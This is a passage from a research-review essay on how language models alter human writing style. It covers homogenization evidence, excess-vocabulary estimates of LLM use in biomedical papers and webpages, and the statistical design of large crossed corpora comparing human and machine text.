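All three models moved all 13 of van Nuenen's markers in the same direction. The increase in dashes looks enormous because the originals contained so few, but the share of stories with at least one dash also rose from 26% to 72%. First-person pronouns fell much less than pronouns did in the essays, probably because it is much harder to tell a personal story without "I" than to argue about cars without it.

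The models also removed causal links that people had written, such as "because" and "as a result," and added phrases such as "looking back." When tuned models continue a text, they also use "because" less than people do.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The request reduced additions more than removals. It cut the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the decreases in first-person pronouns and function words by only 10–15%. Users who want to keep a personal voice may therefore have to restore some of it by hand.

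### Does edited writing become more alike?

A model can change every text in the same direction without making the texts more alike. If it added five commas to each of 100 stories, their comma counts would differ as much as before. To show homogenization, researchers have to measure the spread among texts as well as the average.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), covers more than 880,000 texts, but only part of its evidence is experimental. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts written before ChatGPT, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers. The variance of a score for writing complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average fell less, by 11–29%.

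These models are old, but van Nuenen's results suggest that newer ones have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance of 45 of 58 stylistic features, with a median reduction of 26%.

Homogenization also removes information about writers. Computer models that infer personal characteristics from text were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten text, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For example, the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened, but the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained.

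It doesn't follow that published writing as a whole has become 21–50% less varied, because people edit only some of their texts with models. When a share *p* of texts is edited, the variance of the whole collection is:

V = (1 − p) × V_original + p × V_edited + p × (1 − p) × (difference between the averages)²

Suppose that the original texts have a variance of 1, that editing halves it, and that editing also raises the average score by 1:

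| Share of texts edited | Variance of all texts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

At first, the difference between edited and unedited texts adds as much variety as the editing removes. In this example, the collection doesn't become less varied until more than half the texts have been edited.

Sourati and colleagues also looked for homogenization in published writing, using 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. Writing complexity varied less after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but the abstracts were already becoming more uniform. In the news articles, the variance dropped sharply at the moment of release, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because few reporters could have adopted it so quickly. A change in the site or the sample seems more likely.

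The researchers then used a Granger test to check whether the share of texts that a detector labeled as machine-generated helped to predict later variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile, because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from 63 usable months. Most of those months were also before ChatGPT, when nearly all the texts the detector flagged must have been flagged by mistake. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than the trends.

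Evidence from the wider web is inconclusive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 monthly samples of newly published websites. In months with more machine-generated text, the websites' content was more similar (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation for similarity of style was 0.24, which was not statistically significant. But with only 33 months, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, so style could be converging as clearly as content. In the study's survey, 83% of US adults leaned toward the view that individual styles are disappearing.

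### Estimating use from excess vocabulary

To estimate how many papers a model has touched, researchers can borrow a method from the study of epidemics. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words, in three steps:

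1. Find the share of papers that contained a word in the years before ChatGPT.
2. Extend the trend to a later year to get the expected share.
3. Subtract the expected share from the observed one.

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak used data from 2018 to 2022 to project that 33% of biomedical abstracts would contain the word "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. If language models caused the whole difference, they were used on at least 17% of abstracts. The true share would be higher, because some edited abstracts don't contain "these" and others would have contained it anyway.

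That last group allows a tighter bound. Of the edited abstracts, 33% would have contained the word without a model, so only the other 67% could add to the excess:

minimum share edited = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 25%

Combining words raises the bound further, because an abstract counts if it contains any of them. Kobak and colleagues used one set of 291 rarer words and another of ten common ones, such as "additionally," "crucial" and "insights." The simple gap was 13.6 percentage points for the first set and 13.4 for the second, so they concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. Their preprint had put the figure at 10%. Four words related to Covid had a gap of only 6.9 points at their peak in 2021.

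Holzwarth and colleagues estimated actual use, not just a lower bound, by trying many sets of words with the tighter formula and taking the highest reliable result. The bound should be close to the true figure when nearly all edited papers contain at least one of the words. Their estimates for 2024 were 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers, and the estimate for full papers reached 89% in December 2025.

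These estimates are more sensitive to the projection. Suppose that 98% of papers contain at least one of the words and the expected share is 80%. The formula gives 0.18 ÷ 0.20 = 90%. If the expected share should have been 90%, the estimate would be 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 80%, and at 95% it would be 60%. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes a preprint on astronomy papers that makes the same point: "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it."

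A paper can count toward the 89% because of one polished paragraph, so the figure doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the text. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that writers had used models in 68% of passages from Discussion sections and 32% of equally long passages from Methods sections. In *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, 王 (2026) reports that Andrew Gray of University College London says current tools can't distinguish a fully generated text from one whose grammar a model has polished.

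### Journals, dissertations and the web

The largest study of journals, Siler (2026), covers 7.3 million full articles from four publishers. It identified 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often it used them. An estimated 12% of articles showed LLM influence in 2023 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low, because the method assumes that human and LLM-edited papers never use the words at the same rate. It would therefore miss an edited paper that used them at an ordinary rate.

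Other researchers rely on detectors. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to measure AI writing, and found none before 2023. The Pew Research Center ran a detector on 490,000 English webpages for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

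| Study | Texts | Share with signs of LLM use |
|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, 2025 | 77% |
| Siler | Full articles in many fields, 2025 | 57% |
| Gross and colleagues | US dissertations, 2026 | 29% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All webpages, July 2026 | 10% |
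| Bestvater and colleagues | Webpages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | Over a third |

The estimates are not directly comparable, because a paper with a few excess words and a webpage that a detector flags may contain very different amounts of machine text. Detectors also flag some human text by mistake. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It flagged about 1% of .edu and .gov pages in 2026, so many of those may be false positives too.

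Use seems to vary with the authors' first language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that language models were used in writing 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from other countries. Before ChatGPT, papers from the other countries used the marker words much less often, but by 2025 the two groups used them at nearly the same rate, a form of homogenization across countries. Help with a foreign language can't be the only reason for using a model, though, because Lee found excess vocabulary in Korean abstracts too. The lower bounds for 2026 were 26% in medicine and business and 16% in engineering.

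Comparisons between fields are less consistent. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that marker words grew much less in the social sciences than in engineering, while *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found relatively large increases in some social science journals. The two papers covered different words, years and journals. Percentage growth can also look large for a rare word such as "delve," which rose by 3,700% in materials science.

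Bestvater and colleagues also counted well-known markers on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rates are per 10,000 words:

| Marker | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "crucial" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

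Pew reports that use of the marker words more than doubled from 2023 to 2026, but most of that increase came within 2023. Measured from the second half of 2023, their use rose by only 21%. The earliest figures are an unreliable baseline because pages published after ChatGPT's release were at most a few months old in early 2023 and may have come from a different mix of sites. Nearly all of the increase in em dashes, however, came after 2024.

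A preregistered study of medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, found a similar delay. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before calculating any results, so they could not choose the comparison that looked best. Among 69,632 preprints, the share with at least one em dash in the Discussion section was about 4% through 2023, 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The share hardly changed between two periods before ChatGPT.

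If models caused the whole increase, the tighter formula gives a minimum of (0.203 − 0.042) ÷ (1 − 0.042), or 17%, for 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 68% for Discussion sections in the same year. The two studies cover different papers, but the gap illustrates how much model use can go undetected when only one marker is counted.

### Fashion, imitation and avoidance

Ordinary shifts in fashion among human writers are unlikely to explain a change in vocabulary this large. When Kobak and colleagues applied their method to the years 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. Covid produced larger jumps, almost all of them in words related to the pandemic, such as "respiratory." The words that exceeded their expected share in 2024 were almost all style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. For fashion to explain this, hundreds of verbs with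 no common subject would have had to become popular at once, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

Miletić and Falk tested the link to language models more directly. They compared 37,760 computational linguistics papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, then had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier papers. Some of the words that had become more common in the field were also words that GPT-3.5 added. Others had clearly become more common for a different reason. For example, "prompt" rose because researchers had begun to study prompts.

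Imitation is harder to rule out. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write "crucial" more often, and the excess-vocabulary method would count their papers as edited by a language model. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller and slower than direct editing. Surveys give some support for this. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs to help with writing, close to the estimate of 77% for that year's papers. If most of the excess came from imitation, we would expect the estimate to be well above what researchers report, unless many of them hide their use.

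Avoidance has the opposite effect, as writers delete words that have become notorious and developers train models to use them less. On Pew's newer pages, the rate of marker words hardly changed between early 2024 and early 2026, while the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. A steady rate of marker words is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped using models.

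Avoidance may also exaggerate the differences between countries. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. If so, some of the gap between South Korea (85% in 2025) and the United Kingdom (28%) comes from differences in how carefully authors edit a model's suggestions. Nobody knows whether imitation or avoidance is now the larger source of error. The expected frequencies also become less certain each year, as the last writing from before ChatGPT gets older.

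## What would a larger and more systematic comparison require?

To settle the disagreements between small studies, a larger comparison would have to vary the model, genre, language and prompt independently, as well as include more text. It would also have to examine each combination separately before averaging across them.

### How pooling misleads

Suppose that people use 10 nominalizations per thousand words in fiction and 40 in academic prose, and that a model uses 20 and 30:

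| | Fiction | Academic prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Model | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Difference | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The model's fiction contains twice as many nominalizations as human fiction, and its academic prose contains a quarter fewer than human academic prose. A study that pooled equal amounts of each genre would find that the model uses nominalizations exactly as often as people do. If fiction made up 80% of the texts, the averages would be 16 for people and 22 for the model. If it made up 20%, they would be 34 and 28. Two studies with different mixes of genres could therefore disagree about the direction of the difference even if both counted correctly.

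*MAGE* (2023), a collection of human texts from ten datasets and matching texts by 27 models, shows how differences between human and machine writing can fade when researchers pool texts. Within one kind of text and one model, the two differed noticeably in features such as parts of speech and the use of names and dates. The gap narrowed as the researchers added more kinds of text and more models, until they found no significant difference. Yet a neural classifier trained on the full mixture still reached an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, so human and machine text were still distinguishable, perhaps by features that the comparison did not cover.

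Pooling several models creates another problem, because one can dominate the result. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, counted 7,393 uses of the phrase "a to je to" ("and that is the") in a collection of machine-generated Czech. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 5,966 of them, or 81%. An average over all the models would make one model's repetition look like a general feature of machine-generated Czech.

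### A crossed design

A crossed design includes every combination of the factors it studies. With 12 model versions, 8 genres, 5 languages and 4 prompt wordings, there are 1,920 combinations. With 100 texts for each, the total is:

12 × 8 × 5 × 4 × 100 = 192,000 texts

At 500 words per text, that is 96 million words. The human part would need only 8 × 5 × 100 = 4,000 texts, because the same 100 texts in each genre and language can be compared with the output of every model and prompt.

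| Factor | What it isolates | When a smaller design would do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 model versions | Effects of tuning, company and release | The question concerns one product |
| 8 genres | Habits that weaken or reverse in some kinds of text | The question concerns one genre |
| 5 languages | Habits that appear only in some languages | The question concerns English |
| 4 prompt wordings | Dependence on the exact request | A pilot study finds that wording hardly matters |
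| 100 texts | Ordinary variation between texts | The feature is common, such as nouns |

The choice of models matters as much as their number. A set of 12 could include three open models, each in a base and a tuned version, to isolate the effect of tuning, and two successive versions from each of three companies, to show how much changes between releases. A study of 12 chatbots from 12 companies could measure neither effect. Base models can continue a text without instructions, so they don't need four wordings of the instructions, and generating each of their texts only once would reduce the total to 156,000 texts.

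The four wordings should all make the same request. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) used two to eight prompts for each model, but some asked for an answer "like I am five years old" and others for a formal academic voice. This made the collection more varied, as the researchers intended. However, the collection can't be used to measure how sensitive a model is to wording, because we would expect those requests to produce different styles.

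A larger comparison should also choose the language of its instructions carefully. Some models refused to follow Czech instructions, so Milička and colleagues used English ones to generate the Czech texts. A study of five languages could use English instructions throughout, but it should generate a sample with instructions in each text's own language to check whether the English ones affect the style.

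### How many texts and wordings?

Rewording a request can affect the results more than running the same request again. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found this for the correctness of answers but did not measure style. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in the quantity of output. Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in quantity. The best balance between the number of wordings and the number of runs therefore depends on the feature being measured.

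A pilot study can estimate these variances. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to use them, drawing on generalizability theory, a statistical method for estimating how well a score would hold up under other, equally acceptable conditions. Its subject is the use of LLMs to rate language learners, but the same reasoning applies to style. For one model in one genre and language, with one run per prompt, the uncertainty in the average difference from human writing is:

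standard error = √(V_text ÷ T + V_wording ÷ P + V_rest ÷ (T × P))

T is the number of texts, P is the number of wordings, and each V is a variance. Suppose that the variances are 144 for texts, 9 for wordings and 64 for everything else:

| Texts | Wordings | Machine outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 2.0 |

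Quadrupling the number of texts hardly helps if they all come from a single prompt wording, because they share whatever is peculiar to that wording. Even 25 texts with four wordings give a more precise answer than 400 texts with one. If results barely varied between wordings, one wording would be enough.

One temperature would probably be enough for a study of register, since the Charles University benchmark showed no systematic effect of temperature. A study of vocabulary should include at least two. In the English and Czech texts that Milička and colleagues generated, lexical diversity was at least as high at temperature 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek in Czech.

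### Analyzing the results

The analysis should start from the difference in rates between each machine text and its human counterpart. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such differences over comparing overall averages, because pairing removes much of the variation between items. Suppose rates have a standard deviation of 12 in both human and machine texts, and paired texts have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 1.2. With 100 unrelated texts of each kind, it is 1.7, and a study would need twice as many texts to reach the same precision.

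A mixed-effects model, a kind of regression, can then divide each difference into parts:

difference = overall average + model + genre + language + interactions + text + wording + remainder

In the nominalization example, the overall average is 0, and the genre terms are +10 for fiction and −10 for academic prose, so the regression shows the opposite genre differences that cancel out in pooled data. The interaction terms show whether this reversal is limited to one model or language.

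The analysis treats texts and wordings as random effects, meaning as samples from all those that researchers might have used. Researchers disagree about whether to treat the LLMs the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats them as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't intend to generalize to others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends fixed effects for conclusions about a specific set of models and random effects for conclusions about LLMs in general. If the 12 versions came from six families, they might provide little more evidence for a general conclusion than six independent models would.

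Researchers also need to know how large the differences between machine and human text are compared with ordinary variation among human texts. The Charles University benchmark uses the change between two parts of the same human text as its baseline. This is a good standard for judging continuations, but both parts have the same author. To find out whether a model differs from a person more than two people differ from each other, researchers would need two people to write to the same brief for at least a sample of the tasks.

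Testing many features produces false alarms. If researchers tested 67 features for every combination of 12 models, 8 genres and 5 languages, they would run 32,160 tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 would be significant even if no model differed from people. The Bonferroni correction, which Milička and colleagues used for the 198 comparisons in the English part of their benchmark, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32,160 tests, the threshold would fall to about 0.0000016, and the study would miss many real differences. It would be better to name a few important features in advance, test those strictly and treat the rest as exploratory.

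A larger comparison also needs a plan for missing texts. In the crossed design, each human text has 48 machine counterparts. HAP-E drops a text for every model when one model's output fails. If 1% of outputs failed independently, this rule would remove 38% of the human texts. A mixed-effects model can use incomplete sets, so researchers could keep the remaining outputs and report the failures separately. Some bias would remain, because language models are more likely to refuse certain subjects.

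The last step is to predict results for genres and models left out of the analysis. MAGE's best classifier correctly identified an average of 91% of human and machine texts when it had trained on the same kinds of text and models. This average fell to 87% for unfamiliar models and 68% for unfamiliar kinds of text, where the classifier labeled 62% of human texts as machine-made. It still ranked those texts well, with an AUC of 0.93, and adjusting its cutoff with only 0.1% of the data raised the average to 82%. Researchers could test a claim about style similarly, by estimating a difference from seven genres and predicting it in the eighth. A successful prediction would be much better evidence that the difference is general than a significant average difference over all eight.

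### What the existing corpora can answer

Several existing resources cover parts of this design. M4, RAID and MAGE were built mainly to test detectors, and AI Brown and its Czech counterpart, AI Koditex, were built for linguistic comparison.

| Corpus | Models | Genres | Languages | Prompts | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 6 | 5 sources in English, 1 in each other language | 7 | 2–8 per model | 2023 |
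| RAID | 11 | 8 | English | One template per genre, with chat and non-chat versions | 2023 |
| MAGE | 27 | 7 writing tasks | English | 3 types, 2 of them only for OpenAI's models | 2023 |
| AI Brown and AI Koditex | 13 | Wide range | English and Czech | One basic instruction, plus ChatGPT's prompt for one model | 2025 |

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering every combination of model and genre. It has 34 machine texts for each of 14,971 human ones, generated by 11 models with two or four settings each. Three of the models appear in both chat and non-chat versions, so researchers can use the corpus to test whether chat tuning has similar effects on poetry and news. But the two versions received differently worded prompts, and each genre had its own template, so some apparent effects of tuning or genre could come from the prompt. As Zanotto and Aroyehun point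 out, RAID also does not identify its human authors, so it can't be used to measure how much they differ from one another.

MAGE is more useful for studying model size because it includes versions of OPT with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. All the models continued human texts from the first 30 words, but only OpenAI's also wrote from topics, so MAGE can be used to compare these prompt types only for OpenAI's models.

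M4 covers the most languages, but its texts in different languages also differ in genre and model. The Arabic texts are Wikipedia summaries, for example, while the Urdu texts are news. If ChatGPT's style differed between the two, we couldn't tell whether language or genre was responsible. The best comparison M4 allows is between Bulgarian, Indonesian and Urdu, since all three have news by ChatGPT, but it has no English news to compare with them.

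AI Brown and AI Koditex are the best of the four for comparing registers across models. Each model continued the same 500 English openings and, if it could write usable Czech, the same 676 Czech ones. The comparison can also show which phrases are specific to tuned models. "A testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in AI Brown but never in the human texts, and it is rare or absent in the base models' output. The corpora can't show how much most models' output depends on the prompt's wording, because only GPT-3.5 Turbo received a second prompt.

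Sample size explains little of the gap between the benchmark's Czech and English scores, because using 676 texts instead of 500 would raise the Czech scores by only about 16%.

None of the four corpora includes text from a current model, and researchers still use the older ones. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026), a study of detectors, uses both M4 and MAGE, which has 447,674 texts. Researchers can still test a statistical method on corpora this old, but they can't use them to learn how today's chatbots write. Combining the four would not fill the gaps either, because their tasks and text lengths differ.

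### One genre or many?

Gude and colleagues chose the opposite approach and compared only news, for three reasons. First, genre can affect grammar more than the individual author does, so keeping genre constant makes differences easier to attribute to the source. Second, mixing genres can obscure fine details. Third, generating text in many genres is expensive and may encourage researchers to cover more material less thoroughly.

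The first two are strong arguments against pooling genres, but researchers can address them with a crossed design that compares human and machine texts within each genre, giving eight controlled comparisons in each language. A study of news alone can't show whether its findings would hold for fiction, as Gude and colleagues acknowledge. Using a single genre also doesn't remove every confound, since the older and newer models in their study also differed in tuning and prompts.

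The computation needed for detailed analysis is also manageable, at least in English. The English Resource Grammar took about seven seconds to parse an average sentence from the newer models. English would make up a fifth of the crossed design, or roughly 740,000 sentences. At that rate, parsing them would take about 60 days on one processor, or about one day on 60 processors.

But larger samples from fewer genres and languages are better for studying rare constructions. The crossed design would provide 200,000 words from each model in each genre and language, while Gude and colleagues had about 1.3 million tokens of news from GPT-4o alone. A construction that occurs once per 100,000 words would appear about twice in the first sample and 13 times in the second. Adding languages would also limit which constructions a study could compare, because few languages have a grammar as detailed as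 the English one. The best compromise would be to measure common features across the whole design and study rare constructions in much larger samples from two contrasting genres.

### Practical obstacles

Copyright limits the sharing of human texts more than machine texts. Milička and colleagues can let anyone download their machine texts, but others can only search the human originals online. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using collections that others had already released for research. That solution favors sources such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts over recent fiction, most of which is still under copyright. When researchers can't share the originals, they can publish the measurements for each text so that others can at least check the statistics.

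Companies also withdraw models. Milička and colleagues missed the chance to sample the original version of GPT-3, which they say is "probably lost forever." They now sample closed models first and leave most open ones for later, since anyone with a copy of an open model can rerun it. For closed models, researchers should save every raw response with its date, exact model version and settings. They can't count on regenerating the same text even while a model remains available, because only OpenAI let Milička and colleagues fix the random seed (the number that determines the random draws).

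Undisclosed system prompts make it hard to study chatbots as people use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to continue 7% of the English texts when given a leaked copy of ChatGPT's prompt, compared with less than 1% when given the short instruction. When the instruction to continue came before the text instead of after it, the model produced only about half as much as intended and refused often. A study should therefore say whether its conclusions are about a model or an application. A study of an application should collect its texts within a short period, because a company can change the prompt without notice.

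Finding comparable human texts and checking the taggers in five languages would probably cost far more than generating the machine texts. Milička and colleagues estimate that 500 English words take about 670 tokens, and their Czech texts needed about 40% more tokens per word. If the other languages resembled Czech, the full design would produce about 170 million tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million, that would cost about $3,400, plus charges for the prompts and any hidden reasoning.

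Large open models also need expensive hardware. Gude and colleagues had to run their largest models with quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. A study should test whether quantization changes the style of the text before attributing a stylistic difference to the model itself.

Finding human text from after 2022 may be the hardest obstacle. Milička and colleagues chose an English corpus from 2021 or earlier because people had probably written all of it. They also left translations out of the Czech sample, since the translators might have used machine translation. But models may have seen old texts during training, a weakness that MAGE acknowledges in its own human texts. Gude and colleagues avoided this by using articles from 2025, published after their models' training data ended, but they couldn't be certain that every journalist had written without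 AI.

Even limited contamination makes people and models look more alike. If 20% of the supposedly human texts were typical machine texts, a true difference of 10 nominalizations per thousand words would appear as 8. Researchers could use older texts as the main baseline and pay people to write a smaller new set under supervision, without access to a chatbot. If the two baselines gave different results, the cause could be changes in human writing since 2022, models' familiarity with the older texts, or the artificial conditions of the new ones. Comparing the new set with supervised writing from before 2022, such as exam essays, would help separate these explanations.
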